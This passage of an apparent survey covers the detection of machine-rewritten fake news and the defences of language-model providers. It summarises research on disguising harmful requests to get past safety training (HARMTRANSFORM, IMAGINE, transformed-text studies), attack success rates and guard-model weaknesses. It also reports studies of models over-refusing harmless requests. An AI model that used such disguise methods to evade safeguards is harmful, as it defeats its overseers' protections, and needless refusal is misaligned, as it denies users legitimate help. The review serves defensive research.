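Here *n*ᵦ is the number of verdicts in band *b*, out of *n* in total. On the original LUN articles, Llama 3 was right 87% of the time and had an error of only 0.016. Under the most damaging restyling, it was right 37% of the time, while confidence under attack stayed near 95%. All three models fell below 50% accuracy on all three datasets. This is expected of a judge that relies on style, because the tests reverse the usual link between style and truth.

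Singh and colleagues also tested the models on the sober and lurid rewrites of training articles that come with SheepDog's datasets. The lurid rewrites caused nearly all of the drop in accuracy. This seems to conflict with the results of the sentiment attacks, where neutral rewrites hid the most fakes. But Singh and colleagues report accuracy over both classes together, so fewer false alarms on genuine news could offset the fakes missed in a neutral tone. They also don't rule out that lurid prose makes small models worse at any task. All the rewrites came from GPT-3.5, and much stronger models now exist.

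*FACTGUARD* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead discards the article's style. A language model extracts the topic and events and comments on anything that conflicts with common sense. A smaller classifier then weighs these against the original text, learning when to trust the comments. He, Zhang and colleagues argue that a detector trained on rewritten samples may still fail on styles it hasn't seen. Their method should handle those styles better, but a common-sense check won't catch a plausible falsehood, such as a false report that a library will reopen on 3 June.

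### Invented stories and mixed-truth articles

MANYFAKE, the collection that Wang and colleagues released in April 2026, shows how much harder mixed-truth articles are than wholly invented ones. Its 6,798 articles went through five levels of construction:

1. The topic was one of eight, such as politics, public health or entertainment.
2. The falsehood took one of six forms, from pure invention to a small change in a true claim.
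3. A model revised the article in one of four ways, for example by adding context or true facts.
4. It either repeated the revision up to three times or made three versions and kept the most convincing.
5. A program removed leftover notes and disclaimers.

The claims came from the fact-checking site Snopes, and GPT-5 mini wrote most of the first drafts. The next table shows the percentage of articles that each model identified as fake, averaged over the two procedures at the fourth level. Each figure is based on about 1,130 articles, so chance could move it by up to three points.

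| Model | Bare instruction | Built on a false claim | Small alteration | True claim, wrong context | True claim, invented context | Imitation of a real article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MistralLite 7B | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9 | 16 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 15 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 29 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 | 18 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
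| GPT-4o | 11 | 29 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17 | 24 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 18 |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 72 | 88 | 45 | 48 | 55 | 60 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 66 | 88 | 49 | 45 | 51 | 62 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 80 | 92 | 52 | 57 | 62 | 65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, medium reasoning | 91 | 95 | 63 | 65 | 74 | 76 |

Gemini 3 Flash with medium reasoning detects nearly all of the first two kinds of fake, but misses more than a third of the articles with small alterations. The older models miss almost all of the slightly altered articles.

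Comparing one model's scores along a row is safer than comparing different models down a column. MANYFAKE has no genuine articles, so a model that labelled everything fake would score 100 in every column. GPT-5.1 may have overtaken GPT-4o partly because it is more likely to label any article fake. But that tendency would raise a model's scores in every column, so it can't easily explain why the same model catches 91% of one kind of fake and 63% of another.

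Memory probably explains part of that gap. Most models did best on articles built around a false claim from Snopes, and the fact-check may have been in their training data. GPT-5.1 with reasoning caught 88% of these articles, compared with 66% of stories written from a bare instruction, although both kinds are false at their core. Memory would not help with a false claim about today's news.

Wang and colleagues' scores don't really support their conclusion that reasoning helps mainly with obvious fabrications. With reasoning, Gemini gained 11 points on small alterations and 12 on invented contexts, as much as it gained on stories written from a bare instruction. GPT-5.1 gained nothing overall and lost six points on the bare-instruction stories.

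Gemini caught fakes that cited invented authorities more easily than those with extra true facts, perhaps because an invented expert is one more false detail to notice. Both Gemini and GPT-5.1 did best on articles about AI and technology and worse on public health. Some labels are also unreliable. Two reviewers who checked 480 first drafts couldn't confirm whether 18 were true or false, and articles of that kind stayed in the collection, so some of the fakes counted as missed may not be clearly fake.

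### Can readers tell?

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked people to rate short news texts on two scales, one from machine to human and the other from fake to legitimate. This separates authorship from truth, which the confounded datasets do not do. The study reports 2,318 judgements from 1,054 participants on texts by people and by six models, all of which are now old.

Participants gave machine-written and human-written texts almost the same authorship scores, with a nonsignificant difference of 0.04 standard deviations (*p* = 0.38). Texts from small open-weight models passed as human about as often as texts from GPT-4o. People who said they were familiar with fake news judged authorship more accurately (*r* = 0.35), but familiarity accounted for only about 12% of the variation in accuracy.

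Loth and colleagues' main finding is about authorship. They don't report how well participants separated true stories from false ones, so we can't tell from the study whether readers would catch a rewritten article. About 98% of the texts were machine-written, which left few human ones for comparison.

Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The paper gives a minimum of five texts per participant, which would make at least 5,270 judgements, more than twice the reported total. It also reports that accuracy fell after about 30 texts, but the reported totals average 2.2 judgements per participant, so very few people can have judged that many. The broad conclusion agrees with earlier research on machine-written text, but the details deserve little weight.

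### When false articles are rare

Fake-news detectors have the same problem as misuse monitors, because most of their flags can be wrong when few articles are false. Suppose that 100 articles in a feed of 10,000 are false, and that a detector is right about 95% of the false articles and 95% of the genuine ones. It flags 95 of the 100 fakes, but also 5% of the 9,900 genuine articles, which is 495. The share of its flags that are correct is:

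95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 0.16

In a test with equal numbers of genuine and fake articles, 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct. For even half of its flags to be correct in the feed, it would have to wrongly flag only about 1% of genuine articles instead of 5%. If it still wrongly flagged 5%, but the fakes were small alterations and it caught only 63% of them, as Gemini did in MANYFAKE, about 11% of its flags in the feed would be correct.

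The register confound adds to the false alarms. Imagine a detector that recognises machine prose, flagging 95% of it and 1% of human writing. Suppose that all 100 fakes are machine-written, and that honest newsrooms have used a model to write or polish a tenth of the genuine articles. The detector flags 95 fakes, about 940 honest machine-written articles and 89 human-written ones, so only 8% of its flags are correct. That share will fall further as more newsrooms use these models.

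A detector that is right about only one in six of the articles it flags shouldn't remove articles by itself, but it can still save reviewers work. If they read only the 590 flagged articles, about one in six would be fake, compared with one in a hundred among all the articles. They would still have to work out which ones were fake, and for an article like the altered library notice they would need evidence from outside the text.

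## Comparing an article with its source and with other reports

Unlike a purely invented text, a rewritten one usually has a source that defenders can compare it with. Anyone who puts the altered library notice beside the original will see at once that the dates conflict.

A checker can't tell from a conflict alone which version is false. The library may have postponed its reopening after publishing the first notice, so the checker also needs to know which notice is the latest genuine one.

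RADAR and similar detectors use retrieved reports to produce a score. A more transparent method finds candidate sources, aligns their claims with the article's and flags contradictions for a human reviewer to check.

### Finding the source

*Towards Real-Time Fake News Detection under Evidence Scarcity* (2025) uses an AI agent to do the searching. The agent writes search queries about an article, reads the top three pages, rates their relevance and reliability, and searches again if it has too little evidence.

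The best measurements come from plagiarism research. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest at PAN, a series of academic competitions in text analysis. Language models produced 200 fake scientific papers, each by merging two to four real ones, and competing programs searched 100,000 articles for the originals. Programs were scored on recall, the share of the true sources that appeared near the top of their lists. For example, a program that put two of a fake's three sources in its top ten scored 2/3 for that fake.

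The best program averaged 0.854 for the top ten and 0.963 for the top hundred. It searched with one sentence at a time and combined BM25, which counts shared words and gives rare words more weight, with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a passage's meaning. For the top ten, BM25 alone scored higher (0.577) than embeddings alone (0.445), probably because rewriting often leaves technical terms unchanged. Names might help in the same way with news articles, but the competition didn't test this.

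The fakes were also easier to trace because the organisers had selected ones with recoverable traces of their sources. On a second set without that selection, the best score for the top ten was 0.797, although that test didn't include the overall winner.

### Aligning claims and flagging contradictions

The next step is to match passages that make the same point. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) explains that one plagiarised paragraph may combine several source paragraphs, and that several plagiarised paragraphs may draw on the same source paragraph.

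*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of programs on pairs of papers, most of which shared paragraphs that a model had paraphrased. A program that looked for shared word sequences found only 8% of the paraphrased text. The best embedding model found 82%, but only 58% of the text it flagged was a real match. On an older collection, the embedding model found 45%.

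If finding and aligning worked this well on news, and their errors were independent, a system would complete both steps correctly about 70% of the time (0.85 × 0.82).

The last step is to compare the matched claims. *LLMpedia* (2026) judges whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Evidence refutes a claim only if it states something incompatible. The library's notice refutes "3 June" but can't refute an invented quotation from a builder, because it doesn't mention one.

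Comparing the numbers in an article with those in its source isn't enough to catch every change. *MisSpans* (2026) describes a genuine story in which nearly 40% of institutions reported a drop in international student applications, and a fake version in which almost 70% reported an increase. A program that compared only the percentages would miss that the drop had become an increase.

Reporting each contradiction separately also matters. If an article makes twenty claims, falsifying one lowers the share of supported claims by only five percentage points. A drop that small is easy to mistake for the ordinary errors of a checking agent like Huang and colleagues', which failed to find support for about 4% of claims even in genuine articles. Web searches accounted for about two-thirds of the cost of their checks, so checking should be much cheaper when the program already has the source.

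### Where comparison fails

Breaking news may have no other reports to compare with. In *LiveFact* (2026), annotators can label a true claim "ambiguous" three days before an event and "real" once confirming evidence appears. Models can't make up for missing evidence by judging a report alone. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) found that four models called 98% of invented news passages fabricated, but also 46% of genuine ones. Missing evidence is less of a problem for rewrites than for invented stories, because a rewrite's source is usually already online, though search engines may not have indexed it yet.

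Tests can understate this problem by giving a detector evidence that nobody had when the story broke. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) cites evidence that search engines return pages from after a cut-off date even when the researcher filters by date.

Sources that the public can't read cause a similar failure. *CAAFC* (2026) examined 63 claims for which language models chose a dataset's own evidence over Google's results. The claims concerned particular people or companies, and checking them required information that wasn't public. If a source is behind a paywall, an agent without a subscription could likewise find "insufficient evidence" for a claim that any subscriber could check.

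A slanted rewrite that makes no false claims also gets through, because there is no contradiction to find. Alignment can still reveal an omission, since the library's sentence about roof repairs would have no counterpart in the hostile rewrite. In *What's in the News?*, Zhukova, Ruas and colleagues (2023) proposed using this kind of comparison to study bias. Their system would trace each paragraph to earlier reports, record whether its political slant had changed, and identify what each outlet had left out. They published the design without test results.

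### Measuring overlap

A defender with a large news archive needs a quick way to find copies. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity. If *A* and *B* are the sets of five-word sequences in two texts, then:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = number of sequences in both / number of sequences in either

Suppose each text has 50 sequences and the two texts share 40. Together they contain 50 + 50 − 40 = 60 different sequences, so the similarity is 40/60, or 0.67. If a rewrite leaves only 6 in common, the similarity is 6/94, or 0.06.

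Changing one word in the middle of a text alters five sequences. If the text has 50 sequences, 45 stay the same and the similarity is 45/55, or 0.82, so this measure easily links a lightly falsified article to its source. The similarity falls further for very short texts. The library notice has only 19 sequences, so changing "May" to "June" lowers the similarity to 14/24, or 0.58.

A high score can't distinguish a faithful copy from a falsified one, so a claim comparison still has to follow.

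### Why repeated reports mislead model judges

Finding several reports that agree isn't enough either, because they may all come from one source. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested whether models that judge claims overlook this. Their results, published in November 2026, cover four models from 2024 and 2025. They showed each model 80 false claims about invented people, along with different sets of reports from invented news outlets. The table gives the share of false claims that each model accepted.

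| Judge | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports and a note that they share a source | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| phi4 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Repetition strongly affected the two smaller models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, and the note about a shared source made no significant difference to either. Neither Gemini model showed a statistically significant increase in acceptance when given three copies of a report instead of one, but Gemini Flash already accepted nearly everything after a single report.

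The note lowered Gemini Pro's acceptance too far. Three copies of one story provide about as much evidence as one report, so acceptance should have returned to roughly 0.64, but it fell to zero. Gemini Pro also rejected true claims about invented people.

Forcing the models to choose between true and false doesn't explain the effect of repetition. When phi4 could also answer "unsure", it called 33% of the false claims true after one report and 96% after three copies.

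### Grouping copies and rewrites

Metales and colleagues then tried to remove the copies before a judge saw them. Their text detector compares the five-word sequences in the first 2,000 characters of articles from different outlets. It links articles with an estimated Jaccard similarity of at least 0.6 and groups the linked articles.

In a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, the detector linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet. The true figure is probably higher, since many copies lay outside the sample. In a check of 150 linked pairs, 123 shared a source, most often a news agency or an owner. The other 27 matched because of standard text such as login pages.

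The detector linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of 600 rewrites by three language models. The rewrites' median similarity to the originals was only 0.04 to 0.06.

For these rewrites, the researchers developed an entity-novelty test. It relies on the fact that a rewrite usually keeps the names, dates and figures of its source, while a reporter working independently tends to find new ones. If *E*(*o*) is the set of such details in an earlier report and *E*(*r*) the set in a later one, then:

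novelty = number of details in *E*(*r*) but not in *E*(*o*) / number of details in *E*(*r*)

The test treats the later report as a copy if its novelty is below 0.4. Suppose it extracts "3 June", "six weeks" and "three weeks" from the altered library notice. Only the first is missing from the original, so the novelty is 1/3 and the test groups the two notices together. (The original version also counts quotations, but these turned out to add nothing.)

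The test detected 81 to 91% of the machine rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them, and 74% when the model had added invented details. It wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it detected only 17% of pairs in which journalists had worked from the same source, because journalists usually add details of their own. TF-IDF, a common measure that compares texts by their distinctive words, separated machine rewrites from independent reports about equally well.

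### Does grouping keep false claims out?

The final experiment inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles. Llama 3.2 and phi4 judged the claims twice, once with all the reports and once with only the earliest report from each group. The table shows the share of claims they accepted.

| Claims and the reports that carried them | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per group | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per group |
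|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, real reprints | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| False, machine rewrites | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| False, rewrites with invented details | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| False, two independently written reports | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| True | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

Grouping kept out most of the false claims that spread through copies and rewrites. It failed when two outlets agreed on a lie and each wrote its own article, because neither had copied the other. It also made Llama 3.2 accept substantially fewer true claims, because repetition had made the model more likely to accept those too.

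The result for reprints is partly circular, because the researchers used the same text detector to find the reprints. The rewrites don't have this problem, but they came from only 20 original articles. The judges also saw just the inserted sentence, so a test with whole articles and naturally occurring claims could give different results.

A simpler rule would accept any claim that appears in two separate groups, without using a judge. In an earlier simulation with ten copies of each lie, this rule accepted 57% of the lies. The text detector misses 8% of reprints, and a single miss looks like a second source:

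1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57

The rule also rejected the half of true claims that came from only one source.

Keeping the earliest report in each group could also help against content-rewriting attacks, because the earliest report is often the true source. The experiment didn't test this, since its false claims were already in the first report of each group. The novelty test also can't flag the falsehood itself. "The minister confirmed" and "the minister denied" contain the same names, so a report that contradicts its source can look like a copy.

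### What a watermark can show

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a language model adds as it writes. In a simple version, a secret key marks about half of the possible next words as "green" at each step, and the model chooses green words slightly more often than it otherwise would. Anyone with the key can count the green words, *G*, in a text of *n* words and calculate:

*z* = (*G* − *n*/2) / √(*n*/4)

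Ordinary writing should score close to 0. A 200-word text with 130 green words scores 30/7.07, or about 4.2, which would almost never happen by chance. This test identifies a model more directly than RAIDAR's comparison of rewriting habits, but only if the model adds a watermark. Someone who runs an open-weight model privately doesn't have to add one.

Rewriting weakens the pattern because it changes the words. *DenMark* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the signal in the meaning of short passages. The tests used diffusion language models, which fill in a text in any order rather than writing from left to right as most current models do. With false alarms limited to at most 1% of unmarked texts, DenMark detected an average of 80% of marked texts after another model had rewritten them, compared with 44% for the best of four rival methods. Before rewriting, most methods detected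 more than 95%.

DenMark's robustness makes writing about twelve times slower, raising the time per token (a word or part of a word) from 0.054 seconds without a watermark to 0.64. Another 2026 watermark, from *WoE Wrote It?*, remained detectable in only 35% of paraphrased texts from one model and 57% from another. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote an article.

Detecting a watermark also doesn't show that a text is unaltered. Suppose the library uses a watermarked model to write its notice, and somebody then changes the date to 3 June. A robust watermark survives the change, so the detector still attributes the altered notice to the model. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a robust signal with a fragile one that small edits disrupt. If both are present, the text is intact,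 and if only the robust one survives, somebody has changed it. This method's tampering detection rate was more than 66 percentage points higher than that of the best single-signal method. It doesn't show whether the change made the text false, since an editor who corrects a wrong date also disrupts the fragile signal.

### Signed articles

A publisher can also sign an article digitally. The publisher uses a private key to compute a signature from the text, and readers check the signature with a matching public key. Any change to the signed text makes the check fail. Unlike a watermark, a signature works equally well for human writing and identifies the publisher instead of the model.

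A signature would expose an altered library notice passed off as the original. It would be less useful against a site like DCWeekly, which published rewritten news under its own name and could have signed every article. A missing signature would mean little unless nearly all honest publishers signed their articles.

Signatures are probably most useful for the comparison, because a checker can use them to confirm that the version dated 3 May came from the library. But a signature would still be valid if the library had mistakenly signed a notice with the wrong date, so the checker can't use it to confirm that the date is right.

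## Training models to refuse harmful rewriting, and filtering what they read and write

Before there is a false article to check, a company that runs a language model can train the model to decline harmful rewriting, and can filter what users send and what the model returns. Both defences depend on recognising a harmful request, which is unusually hard when the request is to edit text.

Suppose a user pastes in the library notice and asks a model to change "3 May" to "3 June". An attacker might want this, but so would the library's staff if the roof repairs had overrun. The edit is routine, and the harm depends on what the user does with the result.

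### When refusing makes sense

Let *q* be the share of such requests that come from attackers, *H* the harm from granting one of theirs, and *B* the benefit from granting an honest one. Refusing does more good than harm only if:

*qH* > (1 − *q*)*B*,  so  *q* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

Suppose a false notice does 50 times as much harm as an honest edit does good. The model should then refuse if more than 1 in 51 of these requests, or about 2%, come from attackers. For requests to change a date, the real share is probably far smaller, so the model should make the edit. Safety training can help only when the request contains some evidence of its purpose.

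OpenAI publishes rules for how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. The 2024 version, as quoted in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025), allowed models to translate, paraphrase or summarise a text if they added no significant new information. Taken literally, that rule permits laundering, which adds nothing new. A content-rewriting attack does add information, but the addition may not look significant if it is only one changed date.

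Models are also more likely to produce harmful text when the user has supplied it. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) reports average rates of harmful responses between 32 and 51% for translating, polishing and summarising, with translation the highest. For writing on a given topic or in a given style, the averages were 7 and 10%, and nearly all of those harmful responses came from one old model, Vicuna. Some responses counted as harmful are not mistakes, since moderators and historians need accurate translations of vile material. The models in this study could also look for harm in the text they were given, whereas in a content-rewriting attack that text is benign and the only clue is in the instruction.

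Safety training has an effect when the request is direct. The recent models that Huang and colleagues tested refused most direct requests for a misleading rewrite but complied far more often with less direct ones.

### Ability carries over better than safety

Safety training can't include every way of wording a harmful request, so a model has to apply what it has learned to forms it hasn't seen. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (September 2026) tested whether a model's safety carries over to a new form as well as its ability does. They converted questions and requests using a fixed, reversible rule that changed the form but not the meaning. Eight models learned to work with the converted text, either through further training or from examples in the prompt.

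The researchers then compared each model's results on ordinary and converted text. They measured ability with three standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic, and safety with 100 harmful requests. The table covers the models that had further training, with ability averaged over the three tests.

| Model | Ability, ordinary → converted | Harmful requests answered, ordinary → converted |
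|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.2% → 77.0% | 13.3% → 74.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.9% → 57.9% | 3.7% → 67.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.7% → 49.4% | 18.7% → 69.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.2% → 37.7% | 3.7% → 67.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.3% → 50.6% | 80.3% → 78.0% |

GPT-4.1 mini's ability score fell by about one point, while its rate of harmful answers rose by 61 points. Qwen and Mistral are weaker examples, because Qwen's arithmetic collapsed and Mistral was already answering most harmful requests.

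Part of the rise comes from the training, because a tenth of the examples were harmful and in the converted form. But when Li and colleagues trained Llama 3 without any harmful examples, its rate was still 40.3% on converted requests, compared with 1.7% on ordinary ones. Two models that learned only from examples in the prompt also became less safe. Gemini 3 Flash went from 2.3% to 43.0%, and Claude 4 Sonnet from 0% to 12%. None of Gemini 3 Flash's ability scores changed by more than 7.3 points.

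The problem extends beyond refusals to how often models adopt a user's mistaken view. On converted text, that rate rose from 52% to 69% for Gemini and from 56% to 70% for GPT-4.1 mini.

This is only indirect evidence about rewritten news, because the converted text was unlike anything people normally write, whereas a propagandist can ask for a rewrite in plain English. Li and colleagues limit their conclusions to that artificial setting. The study does show that a model's good record on one form of request gives little assurance about how it will handle another.

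### Adding disguised requests to the training data

Safety training relies heavily on openly harmful requests, so an obvious remedy is to add disguised ones. *HARMTRANSFORM* (Zhu, 2025) generates them through a debate between copies of DeepSeek-V3. Three copies discuss how to disguise an openly harmful request, a fourth summarises the discussion, and a fifth writes the disguised version. A developer could then train a different model to refuse it.

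Zhu tried this on 100 requests. A disguised request counted as a success if it kept its harmful purpose and the test model answered instead of refusing. The debate method succeeded with 36 requests, while a single instruction to one model succeeded with 24. That difference is a little under two standard errors.

Another of Zhu's experiments gives weaker evidence that the debate helps. On 50 requests, the versions written before and after the debate had different outcomes in 14 cases, with the debate helping in eight and hurting in six. If helping and hurting were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 79% of the time. Adding more debaters didn't clearly help, and further rounds of debate tended to make the results worse.

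Topic drift is the more serious problem. In 27 of the 100 cases, the disguised request had lost its harmful purpose, often because the discussion had moved to a related subject. If a developer trains a model on these requests labelled as harmful, the model will learn to refuse harmless questions. Zhu recommends filtering them out, but in the experiment one model both wrote the requests and judged whether they were still harmful. Zhu didn't train a model on the results, so the study measures the quality of the data but not whether it makes models safer.

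Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Forewarned is Forearmed*, trained models on the disguised requests they generated. Their method, IMAGINE, is designed to anticipate attacks that nobody has published yet. A model first learns from 600 examples how to disguise requests. They then train six further versions of it in sequence, each to produce requests that are still harmful and meaningful but have different embeddings from those produced by earlier versions.

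The researchers added 3,000 of these requests to existing safety data and trained three small models on the mixture. The table gives the success rates of two published attacks, GPTFuzzer and ReNeLLM, when the existing data was the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset.

| Model | GPTFuzzer, existing data | GPTFuzzer, IMAGINE added | ReNeLLM, existing data | ReNeLLM, IMAGINE added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
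| Llama 3.1 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.34 |

More data alone can't explain the best results, because GPTFuzzer still succeeded 92% of the time against Qwen when the researchers added simple rewordings instead. But the benefit depends heavily on the attack and the model. ReNeLLM succeeded 78% of the time against Llama 3.1 trained on IMAGINE's requests alone, compared with 24 to 30% after training on any of three standard collections. Adding the requests to a collection from Anthropic raised ReNeLLM's success rate against Llama 3.2 from 56% to 72%. All the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests that each test used only 50 requests, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

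To look for side effects, Liu and colleagues tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The largest drop they report in detail was from 0.30 to 0.21, on questions about public relations. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 0.25, and that model knew almost nothing about the subject even before the training. The larger models' scores rose or fell by a few points. However, MMLU contains few innocent questions that sound dangerous, which are the ones extra safety training is most likely to make a model refuse.

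### False refusals

A model that has learned to associate certain words with refusal may decline to explain how to blow up a balloon. It could also refuse an editor's request to shorten a report on a shooting.

In *Refuse without Refusal* (September 2026), Kim and Kim trace part of the problem to the stock sentence that opens most refusals in training data. They split suitable responses to 256 harmful requests into the stock refusal and the explanation of what was wrong with the request. They then trained copies of the same models on different arrangements of these parts, together with 1,024 ordinary examples. The table shows the share of requests that Llama 3.1 answered after this training, for two sets of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones (XSTest and OKTest) and two sets of harmful requests (AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct).

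| Responses in training | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then explanation | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Stock refusal only | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Explanation, then stock refusal | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Explanation only | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Explanation only, naming the requested act | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

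Dropping the stock sentence raised the share of harmless XSTest questions answered from 39% to 71%. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern. In a further test, the researchers attached the stock refusal only to training examples that contained the word "shoot". The resulting model answered 72% of harmless questions containing "shoot", compared with 88 to 90% for models trained with the refusal attached to a different word.

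Training on explanations alone does make the model slightly less safe, raising the share of harmful requests it answers on MaliciousInstruct from 2% to 6%. If harmful requests and harmless look-alikes were equally common, it would yield 0.32 / 0.04 = 8 extra useful answers for every extra harmful one. Look-alikes are probably much more common in ordinary use, which would make the trade-off even better unless the harmful answers were very dangerous.

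A lower refusal rate can mean either that a model has become better at distinguishing harmful requests or simply that it refuses less of everything. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) finds that system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, mostly do the latter. A standard way to separate the two effects is:

*d*′ = *z*(share of harmful requests refused) − *z*(share of harmless requests refused)

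Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with *z*(0.5) = 0. A higher *d*′ means that the model better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and *d*′ can stay the same if the model refuses more of both. With the stock refusal first, Llama 3.1 refused 98% of MaliciousInstruct and 61% of XSTest, so *d*′ = 2.05 − 0.28 = 1.77. With explanations only, it refused 94% and 29%, so *d*′ = 1.55 + 0.55 = 2.10. Kim and Kim's change therefore seems to improve the model's ability to tell the two kinds of request apart, as well as making it refuse less often. But none of their tests involved rewriting a document.

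### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI introduced safe completion with GPT-5 in August 2025. This method trains a model to give as much help as it safely can, rather than only to refuse or comply. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of somebody who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The model can't tell from the question alone whether the person is planning a celebration or building a bomb. A safe completion might give general safety advice and refer the person to a licensed professional, but leave out the figures.

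Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the training. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a limited one, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. It then practises, and each response earns a reward:

*r* = *h* × *s*

The helpfulness score *h* and the safety score *s* both run from 0 to 1. Suppose detailed, dangerous instructions score *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, a bare refusal scores *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, and general advice scores *h* = 0.5 and *s* = 1. Multiplying the scores gives rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.5, so the model learns to give general advice. If the formula added them instead, the dangerous instructions would get a reward of 1, nearly as much as the refusal's 1.1.

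The researchers compared two models that differed only in whether their safety training used refusals or safe completions. They also compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse. The test used about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. In the first comparison, safe completion made the model safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on the rest. GPT-5 was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on ambiguous requests and 10 points safer on malicious ones, though GPT-5 was also better in other ways.

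GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less harmful. On questions about dangerous biology, 14.7% of them were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

On malicious requests, the controlled model's safe responses scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. But a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety information scores 2, so much of that gain may come from more informative refusals. The human ratings are better evidence. Reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policies judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They rated the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

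*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, keeping the existing boundary between what a model answers and refuses but making the refusals more constructive.

Safe completion should work for some slanted rewrites. Asked for an angry version of the library notice, a model could complain about the six-week closure but keep the mention of the roof repairs. A model can't partly comply with a request for a false date. The text "The town library will reopen on 3 June" is harmless if the library has postponed the reopening and harmful otherwise, but *s* would be the same in both cases. Yuan and colleagues tested requests about wrongdoing, sexual content, hate and private information, but not disinformation.

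### Guard models

Safety training will miss some requests, so companies often add a guard model. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested nine guards from six families, including Llama Guard, WildGuard, GuardReasoner and Qwen3Guard. These guards can classify a user's request alone or read it together with the response.

Reading both the request and the output helps a guard detect harmful rewriting. If a user admits in the request that the library's new date is false, a guard that reads only the finished notice misses the admission. A guard that reads both can also compare the source text with the rewrite to find what the model added or removed. It still can't tell whether an unexplained change of date is a lie, and if the user has spread a task over several conversations, only stateful monitoring could connect them.

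Guards also miss much ordinary harmful content. In one test with 282 harmful responses, the five guards for which Feng and colleagues give detailed results caught 65% to 76%. Refusal-like wording in a response can cause some guards to make more mistakes, though more varied training data seems to reduce this weakness.

### Rewriting a request to expose its purpose

Some defences also use rewriting. *SRD-GUARD* (Wang, Wan and Wang, September 2026) describes a filter that tries to remove the disguise from a request before the main model reads it. One model writes five versions of the request that are more direct but keep its purpose. Four other models then score the original and each rewrite for risk from 0 to 10, and the filter averages their scores.

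Let *S*₀ be the average score of the original and *S*ᵥ the average over all five rewrites. The filter calculates:

Δ = *S*ᵥ − *S*₀

If Δ is positive, the request looked safer in its original wording than it does when stated plainly, which suggests a disguise. The filter combines this with two fixed thresholds:

| Scores | What the filter does |
|---|---|
| Any version scores 6 or more | Blocks the request |
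| Every version scores below 3 | Passes the original on unchanged |
| In between, and Δ is positive | Passes on the riskiest rewrite, with a warning |
| In between, and Δ is zero or negative | Passes on the original, with a warning |

Passing on the riskiest version makes sense because a safety-trained model is more likely to recognise and refuse a harmful request when it is stated plainly.

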